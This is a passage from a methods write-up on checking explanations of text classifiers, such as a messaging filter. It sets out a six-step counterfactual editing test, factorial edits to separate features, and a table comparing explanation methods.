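All of these methods can identify a feature that the filter doesn't use. Suppose the filter responds to currency signs, and most requests for money contain one. A surrogate built on readable features will give weight to "asks for money" if those features don't include currency signs. A direction learned from requests for money will point partly towards currency signs. A language model that names a sparse feature by reading the messages where its value is highest may choose "asks for money", because nearly all of those messages do. The three explanations agree, but they aren't independent evidence, because all three come from messages in which requests and currency signs occur together.

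Hemenway and Wolfe's results raise a similar doubt. Expression and Conventions shared 75% to 90% of their 20 most important features, so many of those features may just reflect good writing in general. For Conventions, features that one researcher had matched to the scoring guide accounted for only 12% to 18% of the importance of the top 15. Either the model scores something other than conventions, or the measures of grammar and punctuation were too crude to detect what it does score. Adding grammatical errors to real essays and scoring them again would help settle this.

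For the messaging filter, the test has six steps:

1. Draw about 200 real messages that have the feature and 200 that don't.
2. Remove the feature from the first set and add it to the second, changing as little else as possible. A language model can write the edits, but a person should read a sample.
3. Measure all the readable features again on the edited messages, to confirm that the intended one changed and to see what else did.
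4. Send the original and edited messages through the encoder and the classifier, and record the change in log-odds.
5. Make control edits of similar size that leave the feature alone, such as paraphrases by the same language model.
6. Compare the results with the change that the explanation predicts.

If the changes in log-odds have a standard deviation of 1.5, the average over 200 messages has a standard error of about 0.11, which is small enough to detect any effect worth reporting. The test needs no access to the embeddings, and every embedding it produces comes from a real text.

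The control edits are essential because rewriting can affect a filter in unexpected ways. When Gajcin and colleagues had a language model surround texts with unrelated content, Granite Guardian's accuracy on one data set fell by 29 percentage points, while the accuracy of the rules extracted from it rose by 4 points. The padding evidently affects Granite Guardian's decisions in a way the rules don't reproduce. This is a defect in an explanation, although Gajcin and colleagues count it as robustness.

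#### When an edit changes several features

Deleting "please send €50" removes a request, a currency sign, a number and a polite word, and shortens the message. If the log-odds fall, any of these changes could be the cause. The analyst can separate the effects of two of them by writing four versions of each message. The table shows invented average log-odds for such a test.

| | No currency sign | Currency sign |
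|---|---|---|
| No request for money | −2.0 | −0.6 |
| Request for money | −1.9 | −0.5 |

The currency sign adds 1.4 whether or not the message asks for money, and asking for money adds only 0.1. An operator who relied on the surrogate would have told users to stop asking each other for money, when they only needed to write "50 euros" instead of using the sign.

With many features, writing every combination takes too long. The analyst can instead make a variety of edits, record how each readable feature changed, and regress the change in log-odds on those changes. This separates the features' effects only if the features don't always change together, and it can't account for a change that no feature describes.

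The effects of editing a graph are harder to isolate. Cunningham and Greene could test whether bridging two communities puts a paper in a particular role by adding one citation and embedding the graph again. But one new link changes many of the 72 counts at once, for both the paper and its neighbours. It may also shift the embeddings of other papers, so the boundaries between roles should stay fixed during the test.

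An analyst will usually start with readable features and measure the vocabulary gap. If the gap is large, sparse features can help identify what the list of readable features is missing. Directions are useful when a concept has good examples, and groups are useful when a system has several sources of input. The table compares these methods and the editing test, which the analyst should run after using any of them.

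| Method | What it needs | What it shows | What it can get wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable features | Messages, outputs, and a program or language model to label features | Which recognisable features predict the output, and how much they leave unexplained | Gives weight to a feature that only accompanies the real cause; labels may be inaccurate |
| PD or ALE along a direction | Embeddings, access to the classifier, and examples of the concept | How the output changes along the direction, and by how much | The direction may include other concepts, or differ from the way real edits move the embedding |
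| Named sparse features | Many embeddings and outputs, and a language model to name features | Concepts that the analyst hadn't thought of | Names may be too broad; the dictionary may change with retraining or omit what the filter uses |
| Groups of coordinates | Embeddings in meaningful blocks, and access to the classifier | Which source of information matters most | Says little about what matters within a block; shuffling creates unlikely combinations |
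| Editing and embedding again | Query access with new messages, and careful edits | Whether changing the text changes the output | An edit may change several features at once |
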